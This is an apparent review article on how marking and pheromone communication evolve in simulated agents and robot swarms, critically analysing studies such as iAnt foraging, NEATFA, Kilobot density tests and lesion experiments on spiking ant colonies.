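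Defectors that wandered into an island also scored more than they would have without it. If 10% of the encounters in an island are with defectors, a cooperator there averages 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 points, and a defector averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1, or 4.6. The marker-users won overall because defectors ignored pheromone and visited the islands only by chance.

The tournament had no agent that followed the pheromone and then defected. Such an agent would spend much of its time where cooperation was most common and would probably outscore the cooperators. If strategies could evolve, a single change to the marker-users' rules could produce this one. The islands are therefore good evidence that marks can bring cooperators together, but weak evidence that they can protect cooperators from defectors.

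Agents could defend themselves better if they remembered how particular partners had behaved. In *Emergent in-group bias*, Miletitch and Raviv (2026) gave foraging robots that played a communication game a memory of each partner and a willingness to interact that changed with experience. The robots came to favour some partners over others without any group labels, however the resources were distributed. *Prosociality under pressure* (Miletitch, Cambier and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, studies how the environment affects cooperation and communication. The group's earlier *First Steps Toward a Swarm Robotics Model of Self-Domestication and Language Evolution* (Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues) presents such swarms as a way to study how language evolved culturally. Remembering partners would help little with anonymous markers, because a forager that follows a false trail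 doesn't know whom to avoid next time. It would help only if foragers could tell one another's marks apart, as bumblebees can.

### What the information is worth

Even agents with the same interests have no reason to spend effort on communication to get information they can get by themselves. In *Evolving cooperative pheromone usage in digital organisms*, Connelly, McKinley and Beckmann (2009) evolved groups of self-copying programs, again without neural networks, that had to find and move to a target area. In the first environment, the organisms evolved search patterns so efficient that they did not need pheromone. In a harsher one, they evolved good search patterns and the use of pheromone, which helped group members finish sooner and with fewer moves. They also coped better with a change in the environment than a hand-designed solution did.

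*Ecological principles for the evolution of communication in collective systems* presents a theory in which the evolution of communication likewise depends on a group's external environment, even when selection acts on whole groups.

Montes-Gonzalez found that robots stopped signalling when they had a compass that pointed to the food, and concluded that communication emerges in proportion to the value of the information it carries.

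His experiment in a larger arena only partly supports that conclusion. He expected signalling to evolve more often there because agents would have more trouble finding food alone, but it evolved in two of three runs, the same proportion as in the small arena. The size of the arena did affect which strategy worked best.

| Strategy | Score in the small arena | Score in the large arena |
|---|---|---|
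| Signal mostly when on food | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| No signalling | 0.574 | 0.387 |
| Signal almost always when off food | 0.600 | 0.229 |

The scores are shares of time spent on food, and the large-arena figures come from new runs in which the robots evolved in that arena. There, robots that signalled on food spent about 15 seconds longer on it in each 90-second trial than robots that did not signal. Robots that signalled away from food mainly revealed their own positions to their partners, which was worse than not signalling.

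A good signal was therefore more useful when the information was more valuable, but it was no more likely to evolve. With three runs in each arena and only one with the compass, the experiment can't show that signalling increases in proportion to any factor. A compass could still make markers redundant, as it did the robots' signals, unless the markers carried other information, such as which food piles were already empty.

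### Colonies of clones

Most researchers who evolved pheromone use in neural networks built colonies whose members had no conflicts of interest. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues used colonies of 15 clones, and each team in Kawamura's first game consisted of 50 clones. Kawamura's teams competed, but each ant sensed only its own team's pheromone, so opponents could neither exploit a team's marks nor lay false ones. These experiments correspond to the case of r = 1, where selection favors a mark if it benefits the colony as a whole.

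Zanlungo and Arita's traffic simulation came closer to modelling agents with mixed interests. Its agents had different networks and competed for the same roads, but they deposited pheromone automatically, so no agent could save itself the effort, hide a slow road, or mark a fast one to keep others away.

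## When marking pays, 2013 to 2019

Even in a colony of clones, where no ant gains by hiding food, marking a trail is only one way for an ant to exploit food it has found. It can also remember where the food was and go back alone, which biologists call site fidelity. Site fidelity requires no marking, but it brings only one ant back, whereas a trail can bring many.

*Synergy in ant foraging strategies* (Letendre and Moses, 2013) compared memory and pheromone trails in simulated colonies modelled on desert seed-harvester ants. Hecker and Moses (2015) summarise the results in *Beyond pheromones*. When seeds lay in clusters, memory and pheromone each raised a colony's success more than tenfold compared with using neither. Both helped less when the seeds were more scattered. Each also worked better when the colony used the other, perhaps because an ant that first reaches a pile by trail can return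 from memory after the trail has faded.

A genetic algorithm tuned the ants' behaviour to each layout of seeds. When Letendre and Moses moved the ants to a different layout, the ants' fitness fell by as much as half.

### Seven tuned numbers

Hecker and Moses turned these behaviours into a program for iAnts, wheeled robots that cost about $500 each. Their laboratory had earlier tried memory and pheromone on single robots and teams of three (Hecker, Letendre and colleagues, *Formica ex Machina*). The iAnt controller is a set of hand-written rules in which evolution could change only seven numbers. It is not a neural network, although the same laboratory later evolved a neural forager, NEATFA.

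A robot leaves the nest in a random direction and at some point starts to search, wandering until it finds an item or gives up. Three of the numbers govern this stage: the chance of starting to search, the chance of giving up and how sharply the robot turns. When it finds an item, it counts the others close by and heads home. It then uses the count, c, to make two separate decisions: whether to tell the others about the site, and whether to go back there itself. The probability of a "yes" is

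P(c) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^c/c!)

with one evolved value of λ for telling and another for going back. A low λ makes the robot act on weak evidence. With λ = 1, a robot that counts one neighbouring item says yes 74% of the time. With λ = 4 it does so 9% of the time, rising to 63% for four items and 98% for eight.

A robot that goes back to a known site makes tight turns at first, then gradually straightens its path and moves away. The sixth number sets how quickly the path straightens.

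The robots could not lay a chemical, so they "laid pheromone" by sending the site's coordinates to a central server. Each of these waypoints started at a strength of 1 and decayed exponentially at a rate set by the seventh number. The server could send a waypoint to a robot that had come home, until the waypoint's strength fell below 0.001 and the server deleted it. The robot then drove straight to the reported place instead of following a trail it could lose. A robot that chose to return to a site from memory ignored the waypoints. Otherwise, it could receive its own waypoint back, which then served as external memory.

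The genetic algorithm evolved 100 simulated swarms for 100 generations. All the robots in a swarm used the same seven numbers, so each swarm was a clonal team. A swarm's fitness was the number of items it collected in an hour, summed over eight random layouts. Sending a waypoint carried no penalty, so waypoints could lower the score only by directing robots to the wrong places.

### Large piles, small piles and poor sensors

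Each layout had 256 items. Hecker and Moses ran the evolution once with perfect sensors and once with errors measured on the real robots. A searching iAnt detected only 55% of the items, and one counting neighbours detected 43%. When a robot navigated to a site 4 m away, the error in its final position had a standard deviation of about 1.5 m.

| Layout | Items per hour, perfect sensors | Items per hour, real sensor errors |
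|---|---|---|
| Four piles of 64 | 190 | 110 |
| One pile of 64, four of 16, sixteen of 4 and 64 single items | 170 | 96 |
| All items scattered at random | 160 | 120 |

Clustered food was the easiest to collect when sensors were perfect, but real sensor errors made it harder to collect than scattered food. Swarms that evolved on clustered food relied on memory and waypoints, so they did worse when that information was wrong. Swarms that evolved on scattered food used neither, so errors only made them miss food items.

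Recruitment evolved most strongly where all the food lay in large piles. There, a single item was good evidence of dozens more, and one robot would have needed many trips to clear a pile. In the mixed layout, an item might be on its own or in a pile of four that its finder could clear alone, so recruits would often have arrived to find nothing. Swarms in that layout evolved to return to small piles from memory and to save recruitment for large ones.

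When robots with perfect sensors counted one neighbouring item, those from the large-pile swarms were twice as likely to send a waypoint as those from the mixed-layout swarms, and equally likely to go back themselves. With real errors, the large-pile robots were 7.8 times as likely to send a waypoint and 3.5 times less likely to go back. Hecker and Moses suggest the large-pile robots needed less memory because they could follow their own waypoints.

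Sensor errors therefore increased recruitment in the large-pile swarms, where robots sent waypoints on lower counts and the waypoints decayed 3.3 times more slowly. The lower counts make sense because a robot that detects 43% of its neighbours and counts two probably has four or five. In the mixed layout, sensor errors reduced recruitment. Robots relied less on waypoints and memory and searched at random more.

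Hecker and Moses then tested the evolved numbers on up to six iAnts, which searched an indoor floor of 100 square metres for barcode tags. On the large piles, numbers evolved with sensor errors collected 14% more tags than numbers evolved without them, both in simulation and on the robots. The simulated result is more reliable because it comes from 100 runs per condition, while the robot result comes from five. Swarms tuned to the mixed layout generalised best. On the other two layouts, physical robots with these numbers collected 93% and 96% as many tags as robots with numbers evolved for those layouts.

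### Is the trail still worth following?

Suppose an ant finds a pile of seeds 30 steps from the nest, takes one and marks its way home. A second ant sets out along the trail as soon as the first arrives, reaching the pile 60 steps after the first ant left it. Meanwhile, other ants that find the pile by chance remove one seed every 10 steps, without marking.

Suppose also that ants can detect a mark until it falls to 5% of its original strength. Without diffusion, a mark then lasts 28 steps if 10% of it evaporates per step, and 298 steps if 1% does. The table compares this pile with others that are nearer or smaller.

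| Seeds the first ant leaves | Steps from nest | Seeds left when the second ant is due | Evaporation of 0.1 | Evaporation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2 | Trail leads to food | Trail leads to food |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | Trail fades on the way | Trail leads to an empty site |
| 64 | 10 | 62 | Trail leads to food | Trail leads to food |
| 64 | 30 | 58 | Trail fades on the way | Trail leads to food |

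When the trail fades while the second ant is following it, the ant loses it about 14 steps from the nest, where the marks are by then 28 steps old.

A trail is useful only if the marks beside the pile last at least as long as the round trip, and it misleads ants if those marks outlast the pile. For a pile of 64 seeds 30 steps away, any mark lifetime between 60 and 640 steps works. For 4 seeds 10 steps away, the range is 20 to 40 steps, so the faster evaporation suits it. At the slower rate, ants would keep following the trail to an empty site for about 260 steps. For 4 seeds 30 steps away, a mark would have to last at least 60 steps but no more than 40. No evaporation rate can satisfy both limits, so the ant does better not to mark at all.

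The same two limits help explain what evolved in the robots. A robot with poor navigation may need several trips to reach a pile, so waypoints have to last longer. It also misses many of the items there, so the pile lasts longer too. In a large swarm, piles disappear sooner, so waypoints should be short-lived.

### What changes in a larger swarm

Hecker and Moses evolved swarms of 1 to 768 robots with perfect sensors in a simulated area of about 11,000 square metres, using a scaled-up version of the mixed layout. Larger swarms evolved to send fewer waypoints, which decayed faster. Their robots also travelled further in straight lines before searching, which spread them out.

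This seems to contradict the comparison of ant species by Beckers, Goss and colleagues, in which larger colonies relied more on trails. Hecker and Moses suggest that large colonies may simply specialise in more clustered food. Also, unlike ant trails, their robots' waypoints don't depend on traffic, so a single waypoint can guide a robot however small the swarm is.

Other swarms evolved with neither memory nor waypoints, to test the value of information. Swarms with both collected 46% more on average. Because this control removed the two together, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from communication. Movement also mattered a great deal. Among swarms of 768 robots without information, those that had evolved at that size collected 59% more than those using parameters evolved for six robots.

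Heavy recruitment could also trap the evolutionary search. One run converged on a strategy with a very high rate of waypoints and poor dispersal, which collected only 37% as much as the best one.

Robots could not collide in these simulations. On the real floor, six robots each collected 56% as much as a robot working alone, compared with 79% in the matching simulation. Hecker and Moses think the gap widens because robots get in one another's way. Waypoints could make this interference worse, since they bring robots to the same place.

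### Traffic jams and a right of way

Crowding on a trail can stop pheromone use from evolving. Fujisawa, Ichinose and Dobata (2019), in *Regulatory mechanism predates the evolution of self-organizing capacity in simulated ant-like robots*, simulated swarms of 30 robots in a corridor 9 m long and 0.9 m wide, with food at one end and the nest at the other. Each robot was 15 cm across, so six side by side would block the corridor.

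Each robot had four on-off genes instead of a neural network. One determined whether it could detect pheromone. The other three determined whether it stood still or backed away after a collision, with one gene each for when it was searching, carrying food home and following a trail out. The designers made robots always leave pheromone behind them when carrying food, so only the response to pheromone could evolve.

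The population consisted of 200 clonal swarms, and a swarm's fitness was the number of trips its robots made from the food to the nest. At first no robot could detect pheromone or back away. Swarms whose searching robots backed away soon took over, because their robots got stuck less often. The best possible design was then two mutations away. In that design, robots could detect pheromone, and robots following a trail backed away from robots carrying food, which gave the carriers right of way.

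A swarm that gained detection first did worse than its ancestors because its robots crowded onto the trail and blocked one another. Biologists call this a fitness valley, an intermediate form that is less fit than the one before it, even though a fitter one can evolve from it. Gaining the traffic rule first did no harm, because the robots could not yet follow trails and the gene for backing away while following had no effect.

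In 44 of 50 runs, the winning lineage acquired the traffic rule first and then detection. In five, it acquired detection first. The remaining run took a longer route, but also acquired the traffic rule before detection.

The useless gene could help before it had spread to every swarm. With a mutation rate of 0.001 per gene, a swarm gains detection about once every 1,000 generations. If 50 of the 200 swarms carry the traffic rule by chance, one of them will gain detection about once every 20 generations. Swarms that gained detection first never grew beyond 1% or 2% of the population before the winning design arose from them. With two to four such swarms, the second mutation would take 250 to 500 generations on average. Geneticists call this route stochastic tunnelling, because the population reaches the final form without ever consisting entirely of the intermediate one.

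The study adds a second difficulty to the one faced by earlier attempts to evolve trails. Depositing and following trails may still do harm if the agents can't cope with the resulting traffic. The solution depended partly on how the designers set up the genes. Fujisawa and colleagues already knew from work with real robots which traffic rule was best, and they gave it its own gene, which had no effect until detection evolved. In a neural network, a mutation that changes how an agent reacts to collisions on a trail could easily change its other behaviour too.

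They do consider one such link, a single gene that would make robots back away both while searching and while following. The traffic rule would then evolve first, as a by-product, because backing away helps searching robots. In the team's earlier experiments, 4 to 10 real robots needed the same rule without a narrow corridor, in an arena 3.6 m square. Some ants also give way to nestmates returning with food.

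### When marks fill the floor

Markers can also fail because there are too many of them. In *Cooperative Transportation of Robot Swarm Using Pheromone Communication*, Fujisawa, Imamura and Matsuno used ethanol as a pheromone for real robots and found that communication was effective when the robots were thinly spread. In *Testing the limits of pheromone stigmergy in high-density robot swarms*, Hunt, Jones and Hauert (2019) tested the effect of density with much larger swarms.

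Hunt and colleagues studied exploration rather than foraging, using markers that repelled robots. The robots were Kilobots, 33 mm across, which started in the middle of a 3 m by 2 m arena. An overhead projector put a spot of blue light just behind each robot twice a second, and each spot lasted about 140 seconds. A robot that sensed blue light turned left or right at random and moved forward for up to 1.5 seconds. Otherwise it wandered. Hunt and colleagues wrote these rules by hand rather than evolving them. In the control, robots ran the same program but could not sense the light.

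The researchers measured coverage as the share of 20 cm squares that robots had occupied in the previous 10 seconds. The table shows the level at which coverage settled.

| Swarm | Coverage without sensing marks | Coverage when avoiding marks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 real robots | 30% | 36% |
| 324 real robots | 64% | 66% |
| 64 simulated robots | 33% | 37% |
| 324 simulated robots | 73% | 62% |

With 64 real robots, avoiding marks also raised the share of the arena visited at least once from 72% to 90%. With 324 real robots, neither measure showed a reliable lasting gain, although the swarm still spread out faster at the start. In simulations of 324 robots, marks were clearly harmful.

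The change occurred because a robot can no longer use marks to find places others haven't been once nearly the whole floor is marked. With 324 robots, large areas of the floor turned blue, and a robot in the middle of one kept turning without getting out. Real robots that avoided marks still spent 77% of their time on marked floor, hardly less than the 79% for robots that could not sense the marks. With 64 robots, the figures were 56% and 67%.

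Density seems to matter more than the number of robots. Halving both the simulated swarm and the arena gave much the same pattern. Avoiding marks helped when robots took up no more than about 2% of the floor and hindered them above about 3%. Halving how long the marks lasted reduced the harm but did not remove it, and doubling it increased the harm. When Hunt and colleagues stopped robots from marking places that already had a fresh mark, the simulated swarms spread out faster at first but covered less of the arena in the long run.

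The result fits Kawamura's ant games, in which repellent marking worked in small teams but lost to attractive marking in large ones. Kilobots cannot steer precisely and could not tell a fresh mark from an old one, so they had no way to choose the less heavily marked direction. The Kilobot result therefore does not show that repellent marking always fails in large groups.

### Marks against word of mouth

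Karpul's master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Emergent Communication* (2009), compared leaving marks with direct communication by evolving separate populations with no communication, word of mouth, marks or both.

Each population had 500 agents on a 500-by-500 grid. Agents that used word of mouth went up to an agent that knew the location of food or a base and took the information from it. Agents that used marks left these locations on the ground for others to read. Every agent gained energy by eating food, but gained much more by carrying food to a base, which it could not see from a distance.

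Karpul controlled the agents with handwritten decision trees for eating and for carrying food, not with neural networks. Evolution adjusted how much an agent could carry, the energy levels at which it pursued each goal, and which goal came first. In each generation, the best 100 agents produced 400 offspring. The scores below are from the last of ten generations and combine food eaten and food delivered, with more weight on deliveries.

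| World | No communication | Word of mouth | Marks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One food source, nobody informed at the start | 3,019 | 9,192 | 8,697 | 9,590 |
| One food source, everybody informed | 21,549 | 10,725 | 10,136 | 10,161 |
| Twenty sources and a base, nobody informed | 9,063 | 93,622 | 95,780 | 113,908 |
| One source and a base, 20% know both locations | 10,384 | 131,421 | 106,443 | 133,892 |

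Communication helped most when agents had a base to find. When every agent knew where the food was, those that could not communicate did about twice as well as those that could. This seems to support Scheutz and Schermerhorn's *The Limited Utility of Communication in Simple Organisms*, which found that communication brought simple foragers only limited benefits and harmed them in some environments.

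Scores from earlier generations suggest a different explanation. At the start, all four kinds of population scored about 15,270 in that world, so the ability to communicate did no harm in itself. Three generations later, the communicating populations had fallen to about 9,000, while the one that could not communicate had risen above 21,000. Karpul selected agents on their total score across all the worlds. Communicators could earn most of their score by delivering food, and they probably evolved to look for a base even where there was none. Agents that could not communicate rarely found a base, so they evolved to eat food instead.

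Word of mouth usually did better than marks, by about 23% in the last row of the table. Karpul had expected the opposite, because a large grid can hold far more messages than 500 agents can carry. One possible reason word of mouth did better is that an informed agent takes its information to places where other agents are, while a mark stays where it was dropped. Having both was not reliably better than having word of mouth alone. With only four populations of each kind, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

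The marks in this comparison also differed from pheromones. Each contained the coordinates of food or a base, and it did not fade over time or grow stronger when agents marked the same place again. Because the food grew back in the same spot, the marks rarely misled Karpul's agents, which could follow very old ones and still find food, unlike ants on an old trail to a pile of seeds.

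## Testing whether evolved networks need their markers, 2017 to 2026

Evolved agents may leave markers yet perform just as well without them. Zanlungo and Arita found this in their traffic simulation under mild crowding, but not under severe crowding. Later researchers ran similar tests on evolved foragers and other simulated agents. Some switched off the markers in networks that had finished evolving, some evolved new networks without markers, and one penalized agents for marks that never appeared. The results ranged from complete collapse to no change, partly because the researchers disabled the markers in different ways.

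### Evolving the wiring

Most networks in earlier experiments had fixed wiring, and evolution set only the strength of each connection. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolves the wiring as well. It starts with very small networks. A mutation can change a connection's strength, add a connection, or split an existing connection by inserting a new neuron. Each new connection gets a serial number, so when the program combines two parents with different wiring, it can match the connections they share.

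A new neuron usually makes a network worse at first, because its weights still need tuning. NEAT therefore sorts networks into species by how different they are:

δ = (c₁E + c₂D) / N + c₃W

D and E count the connections that only one of the two networks has. E counts those newer than any connection in the other network, and D counts the rest. N is the number of connections in the larger network, W is the average difference in weight between shared connections, and the three constants set how much each part matters. Suppose the larger network has 20 connections, four connections appear in only one of the networks, and the shared weights differ by 0.5 on average. With c₁ and c₂ at 1 and c₃ at 0.4, the distance is 4/20 + 0.2, or 0.4.

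Each network's fitness score is divided by the number of networks in its species. A network that scores 100 in a species of 40 counts as 2.5, while one that scores 60 in a species of five counts as 12. This gives a small species with unusual wiring time to improve before it has to compete on equal terms.

### A swarm that stopped without pheromone

Ericksen, Moses and Forrest used NEAT to evolve a controller called NEATFA for simulated foraging robots in *Automatically Evolving a General Controller for Robot Swarms* (2017). The robots had 30 minutes to collect 256 seeds from an arena 10 metres square. The task and its three seed layouts came from Hecker and Moses's work on iAnts.

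Every robot in a swarm ran a copy of the same network. Its inputs covered the robot's heading, the light above the nest, nearby robots, whether the robot was holding or touching a seed, and whether there was pheromone nearby. Two outputs set the wheel speeds, and a third laid a drop of pheromone. Robots picked up seeds and dropped them at the nest automatically, and the swarm scored one point for each pick-up and two for each delivery.

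The pheromone sensor gave much less information than those in most ant simulations. It read +1 if there was a drop within 10 cm and −1 if there was not, and it did not indicate direction or strength. A robot could tell that it had left a marked area, but not which way to turn to get back.

Evolution ran for 300 generations with 100 networks in each. On the mixed piles, the evolved swarms collected 9.7% of the seeds with two robots and 98.4% with 30. The 30-robot swarm did about 3% better than the iAnts' hand-written rules with tuned parameters, while a swarm of eight did 38% worse.

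Ericksen and colleagues saw no robots following pheromone to the piles, so they stopped the evolved robots from laying it. Collection fell to nearly zero. The robots depended on pheromone, but apparently not for recruiting one another to food. Unlike the iAnts' waypoints, the pheromone did not seem to help the swarm exploit piles, since controllers that evolved with scattered seeds did better on piles than controllers that evolved with piles.

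### One robot and its own marks

Ericksen, Aggarwal and Moses (2019) helped clarify what the pheromone did in *On the Minimal Set of Inputs Required for Efficient Neuro-Evolved Foraging*, which tested NEATFA controllers on one robot alone in the arena. They disabled one group of inputs at a time by fixing it at a constant value, and did not re-evolve the network afterwards.

Disabling the compass did no harm. Without the nest light or the input for holding a seed, the robot delivered almost nothing. With the pheromone input fixed at 1, as if the robot were always near a drop, it collected about half as many seeds as before.

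A lone robot's marks can help it only as external memory, as pheromone had helped Kawamura's lone ants. When the robot left the marked area, it turned back sharply, so the marks seem to have outlined the area it was working in. Ericksen and colleagues left open whether robots in a swarm also use one another's marks.

The two NEATFA tests removed the same information, because a sensor stuck at "no pheromone" is as uninformative as one stuck at "pheromone". But the loss was nearly total in the swarms and only about half for the lone robot. Differences in the number of robots and in the controllers may account for some of this gap, and the value at which the sensor was stuck could account for the rest. For example, a robot that turns sharply whenever it senses no pheromone will keep turning if its sensor always reads "no pheromone", and may get nowhere.

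Fixing the input at 1 also caused trouble, because it made robots hesitate to move forward. Some of the drop in seeds collected may therefore reflect a disrupted wheel command rather than a loss of memory. The size of the drop also depended on which other inputs still worked. In the world with mixed piles, a robot with a reduced set of inputs collected 39 seeds, but only one when the experimenters also blocked pheromone. With scattered seeds, blocking pheromone reduced collection from 50 to 23.

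### Evolved ants with no control for pheromone

Vaughan also evolved wiring and weights, in response to AntFarm's failure to produce cooperative foraging. Evolution controlled only how the ants moved. They picked up and dropped food automatically, and a compass pointed to the nest. An ant carrying food always laid pheromone, in amounts inversely proportional to the time since it picked up the food.

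Under this rule, the trail gets stronger towards the food as long as evaporation is slow. If 1% of the pheromone evaporates per step, the mark beside the food is about 22 times as strong as the mark at the nest at the end of a 30-step trip home. At 10% per step, the trail would be weakest about ten steps from the food, and an ant setting out from the nest would walk towards weaker marks for most of the way. Vaughan tried several evaporation rates to see how they affected evolution.

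The evolved network reproduced the behaviour of a hand-written controller with five conditions. This shows that neuroevolution can find a rule for following pheromone, but not that the colony needed to follow it. The ants could sense food in neighbouring cells and had a compass, so they could have foraged alone. The comparison included no controller without pheromone. With the hand-written controller, pheromone sometimes misdirected the colony. All the ants left a large pile of food for a small one nearer the nest, and the trail to the large pile had evaporated by the time they finished the small one.

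### The spiking colony with and without pheromone

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues ran a fuller set of comparisons using a colony of 15 ants, each controlled by a copy of the same spiking network. The colony's score rose mainly when it delivered food and fell slightly with each drop of marker.

The ants' use of marker changed as they evolved. Early colonies left small patches near the nest and the closest food. By generation 200 the marker was densest around the nest and the food piles, and by generation 600 it covered almost the whole grid. Later it formed distinct paths between the piles and the nest. The correlation between seeing food and dropping marker rose from 0.14 in generation 10 to 0.31 in generation 1,600. The researchers suggest that the deduction for each drop discouraged useless marking. If all 15 ants dropped marker at each of the 2,000 steps, the colony would lose 1,500 points,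 about the value of seven deliveries.

For the final tests, each world had three piles of 50 units of food. The researchers ran 100 trials with each of four colonies and moved the nest between trials.

| Colony | Median food collected, out of 150 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved with pheromone | 137 | 9.0 |
| Hand-written rules with pheromone | 117.5 | 19.6 |
| Evolved without pheromone | 97 | 60.0 |
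| Evolved with pheromone, sensing then switched off | 0 | 0.9 |

The last row is a lesion test. It shows that the evolved network depended on its pheromone sensors, but not that pheromone was worth 137 units of food. The rest of the network had evolved with those sensors working, so it had never needed to forage without them. A network that evolved without the sensors might have developed other ways to find food and collected more than the lesioned one.

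The colony that evolved without pheromone gives a better measure of how much pheromone helped, because it had 1,700 generations to find other ways to forage. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest that it may have relied more on its food and wall sensors. The colony with pheromone collected 40 more units than this re-evolved control, or 41% more.

### A missing scent or a missing input

The drop to zero is larger than a loss of information alone would suggest. The ants could still see food in front of them and smell the nest, so even an ant wandering at random should occasionally have brought food home.

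The sensor's design may explain this. Only one of the three pheromone neurons fires at a time, and the middle one fires if there is a tie. On clean ground, all three cells ahead contain zero, so the middle neuron should fire. An intact ant therefore always has one pheromone neuron firing, even where there is no pheromone.

Switching off the sensors silences all three neurons, which never happened while the network evolved. In the evolved colony, the middle neuron's activity was positively correlated with moving forward (0.27 in generation 10 and 0.12 in generation 1,600). Silencing it may have deprived the ants of a current they needed to walk. Montes-Gonzalez gave the same warning about signals that are almost always on.

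An experimenter could avoid this problem by stopping the deposits and leaving the sensors alone. The middle neuron would then keep firing, as it does on clean ground, and the ants would lose only the information in the marks. Measuring how far the ants walked after each kind of lesion would also show whether they had lost their way or just stopped moving.

Neither the lesion test nor the re-evolved control shows whose marks the ants were using. Each ant could smell its own trail as well as those of its 14 nestmates, so some of the 40 units could have come from ants using their own trails as external memory.

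### A hundred trials of two networks

The figure of 40 units has a more basic weakness. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues plot the fitness of one evolutionary run with pheromone and one without. The 100 trials show how two particular networks performed from different nest positions, but not how much the results would vary if evolution started again from other random networks.

Variation between evolutionary runs can be large. The three runs that Montes-Gonzalez evolved under identical conditions produced three different signalling strategies. If the median amount collected by ant colonies varied between runs with a standard deviation of 30 units, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 42. With only one run in each condition, a gap of 40 could therefore easily be luck. With 20 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference would be 9.5, and a gap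 of 40 would be strong evidence of a real effect.

The control colony's scores had a standard deviation of 60. The maximum for scores between 0 and 150 is 75, which occurs only when half the trials score 0 and half score 150, so the control colony must have collected nearly everything in some trials and almost nothing in others. The pheromone colony's main advantage may have been its reliability, which a comparison of medians understates.

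The colony's lead over the hand-written rules is harder to interpret, because those rules also used pheromone. *Exploring Parameter and Hyper-Parameter Spaces of Neuroscience Models on High Performance Computers* (Yegenoglu, Subramoney and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the colony, with a smaller network of 250 connections evolved for 800 generations. It did not beat the hand-written rules. Its ants needed 15,000 to 20,000 steps to finish the task, compared with about 15,000 under the rules. The gap narrowed when the researchers made pheromone evaporate faster and spread less.

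The later network had nearly three times as many connections and evolved for more than twice as long, and either difference could explain why it performed better. In pilot experiments for the later study, Jimenez-Romero and colleagues noticed that the number of neurons seemed to affect whether the ants came to use pheromone at all. A colony may therefore ignore its markers because its network is too small, even where markers would be useful.

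### A thousand copies of a solitary agent

In the spiking colony, selection acted on the ants' performance as a group. In *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization*, Takata, Maruyama and colleagues (2024) instead evolved a network for a single agent. The agent moved around a field with five randomly placed hills of slowly evaporating pheromone, and its score was the amount of pheromone it sensed in 1,000 steps. Evolution set the network's 82 weights, and within about 100 generations the agent could climb the hills as well as a hand-written rule.

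Every ten generations, the researchers copied the best network into 1,024 agents and put them in a field without hills. Each agent automatically left a fixed amount of pheromone just behind it, so all the pheromone in the field came from the agents. These group trials did not affect which networks reproduced.

The agents still formed groups. At generation 100 they moved in wavy lines that looked like ant trails. Some stayed in one area, while others roamed widely. By generation 500 most had gathered in stationary clusters. After generation 1,000 the clusters grew slightly and began to move, and the agents sensed less pheromone on average. A lone agent's score hardly changed over these later generations.

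The agents' pheromone was a cue, because they could not choose whether to deposit it and their response to it had evolved for climbing hills. This suggests one way that marking and following could evolve even though each is useless without the other. If ancestors already approached a similar scent for another reason, such as finding food, the first agents to leave marks would have had followers from the start.

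Random mutations can explain the later changes in group performance, as Takata and colleagues also suggest. Many different networks climb hills equally well, so mutations can accumulate without affecting a lone agent's score. The same mutations can greatly affect the group's score when 1,024 copies interact. Across ten evolutionary runs, networks with similarly high individual scores produced very different group scores.

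The group score measured how much of one another's pheromone the agents sensed, so a crowd that sat still in its own scent scored well. The agents had no food to find, and the fall in the score after generation 1,000 doesn't show that the groups had become worse at anything useful.

Takata and colleagues also found that groups tended to do better when the mutual information between an agent's sensors and its movements was lower (average correlation −0.41 over the ten runs). They suggest that collective behaviour works best when agents rely less on information from the environment. But an agent that has stopped at a pheromone peak has almost constant motor output. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of that output, so it would be close to zero even if the agent had used the pheromone to decide where to stop.

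### Traces that led to idle agents

Automatic deposits did not lead to trail following in an earlier experiment, reported in *The influence of environmental circumstances on the emergence of Group and Swarm* (Planting, 2015). Twenty-five agents searched for food on a 100-by-100 grid. At each step, every agent added 1 unit of trace to its square, and 0.1% of the trace decayed. Each agent had its own neural network, which controlled how it searched, but carrying food home was automatic. Selection favoured individuals with the most energy.

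Planting evolved ten populations for each of three food layouts, then compared how the agents behaved normally and when they could sense neither traces nor one another. He found no significant increase in trail following. In a larger follow-up with scattered food, agents did significantly better without these inputs. He suggests that the extra inputs acted as noise in a network that was already large, with 23 inputs and 25 hidden neurons. Because the test removed both kinds of input together, the harm could have come from reacting to other agents rather than to traces.

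The traces were probably poor guides to food. Many agents stood still in the nest when they could not detect any food, and others got stuck against a wall. An agent that passes through a square leaves 1 unit there, while one that stands still for 100 steps leaves about 95, so the strongest traces would have marked idle agents. The traces also lasted too long to show where agents had been recently, since 61% of a trace remained after the 500 steps of a generation.

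The evolutionary search was limited too. Starting weights ranged from −5 to 5, but a typical mutation changed a weight by only 0.05. Without selection, 500 generations of mutations would shift a weight by about 1.1. Evolution may have done little more than select among the 25 starting networks. Consistent with this, the agents' scores stopped rising within the first 100 generations.

Planting measured trail following by the variation in trace strength across the grid, which is ambiguous because it rises both when agents follow one another's trails and when they stand still. The null result is good evidence that this system did not produce useful trail following, but weak evidence about whether individual selection can produce it, because several other features of the design hindered it.

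### Marks that agents paid for but never made

If marking uses energy, removing markers also leaves a colony with more energy for other activities, so its results reflect both changes. In a sham control, agents still spend the energy but leave no marker.

*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) used this design in a simulation called Genesis. Its 512 agents lived on a grid of two chemicals, u and v, that reacted and spread. Agents could move, stay idle or secrete a third chemical, S, for 0.05 units of energy. Genesis had no score for success. New agents survived if the running cost of their genome stayed below a limit.

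In the sham condition, an agent that secreted S lost the same 0.05 units, but the program added no S to the grid. Sharma ran each condition ten times for 50,000 generations and measured the complexity of the agents' behaviour by how many new patterns appeared in their sequences of actions. The average level of S was 0.48 in the real condition and zero in the sham condition, but behavioural complexity was 0.068 in both.

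Sharma concludes that changing the environment in this way was not enough to make behaviour more complex. But the agents may have been unable to detect the change. The paper lists their sensory inputs as their own energy and the levels of u and v in nearby cells, with no sensor for S, and its equations for u and v do not contain S. If that description is complete, S could not influence what an agent did, and the two conditions should have given the same result whether or not marking was useful.

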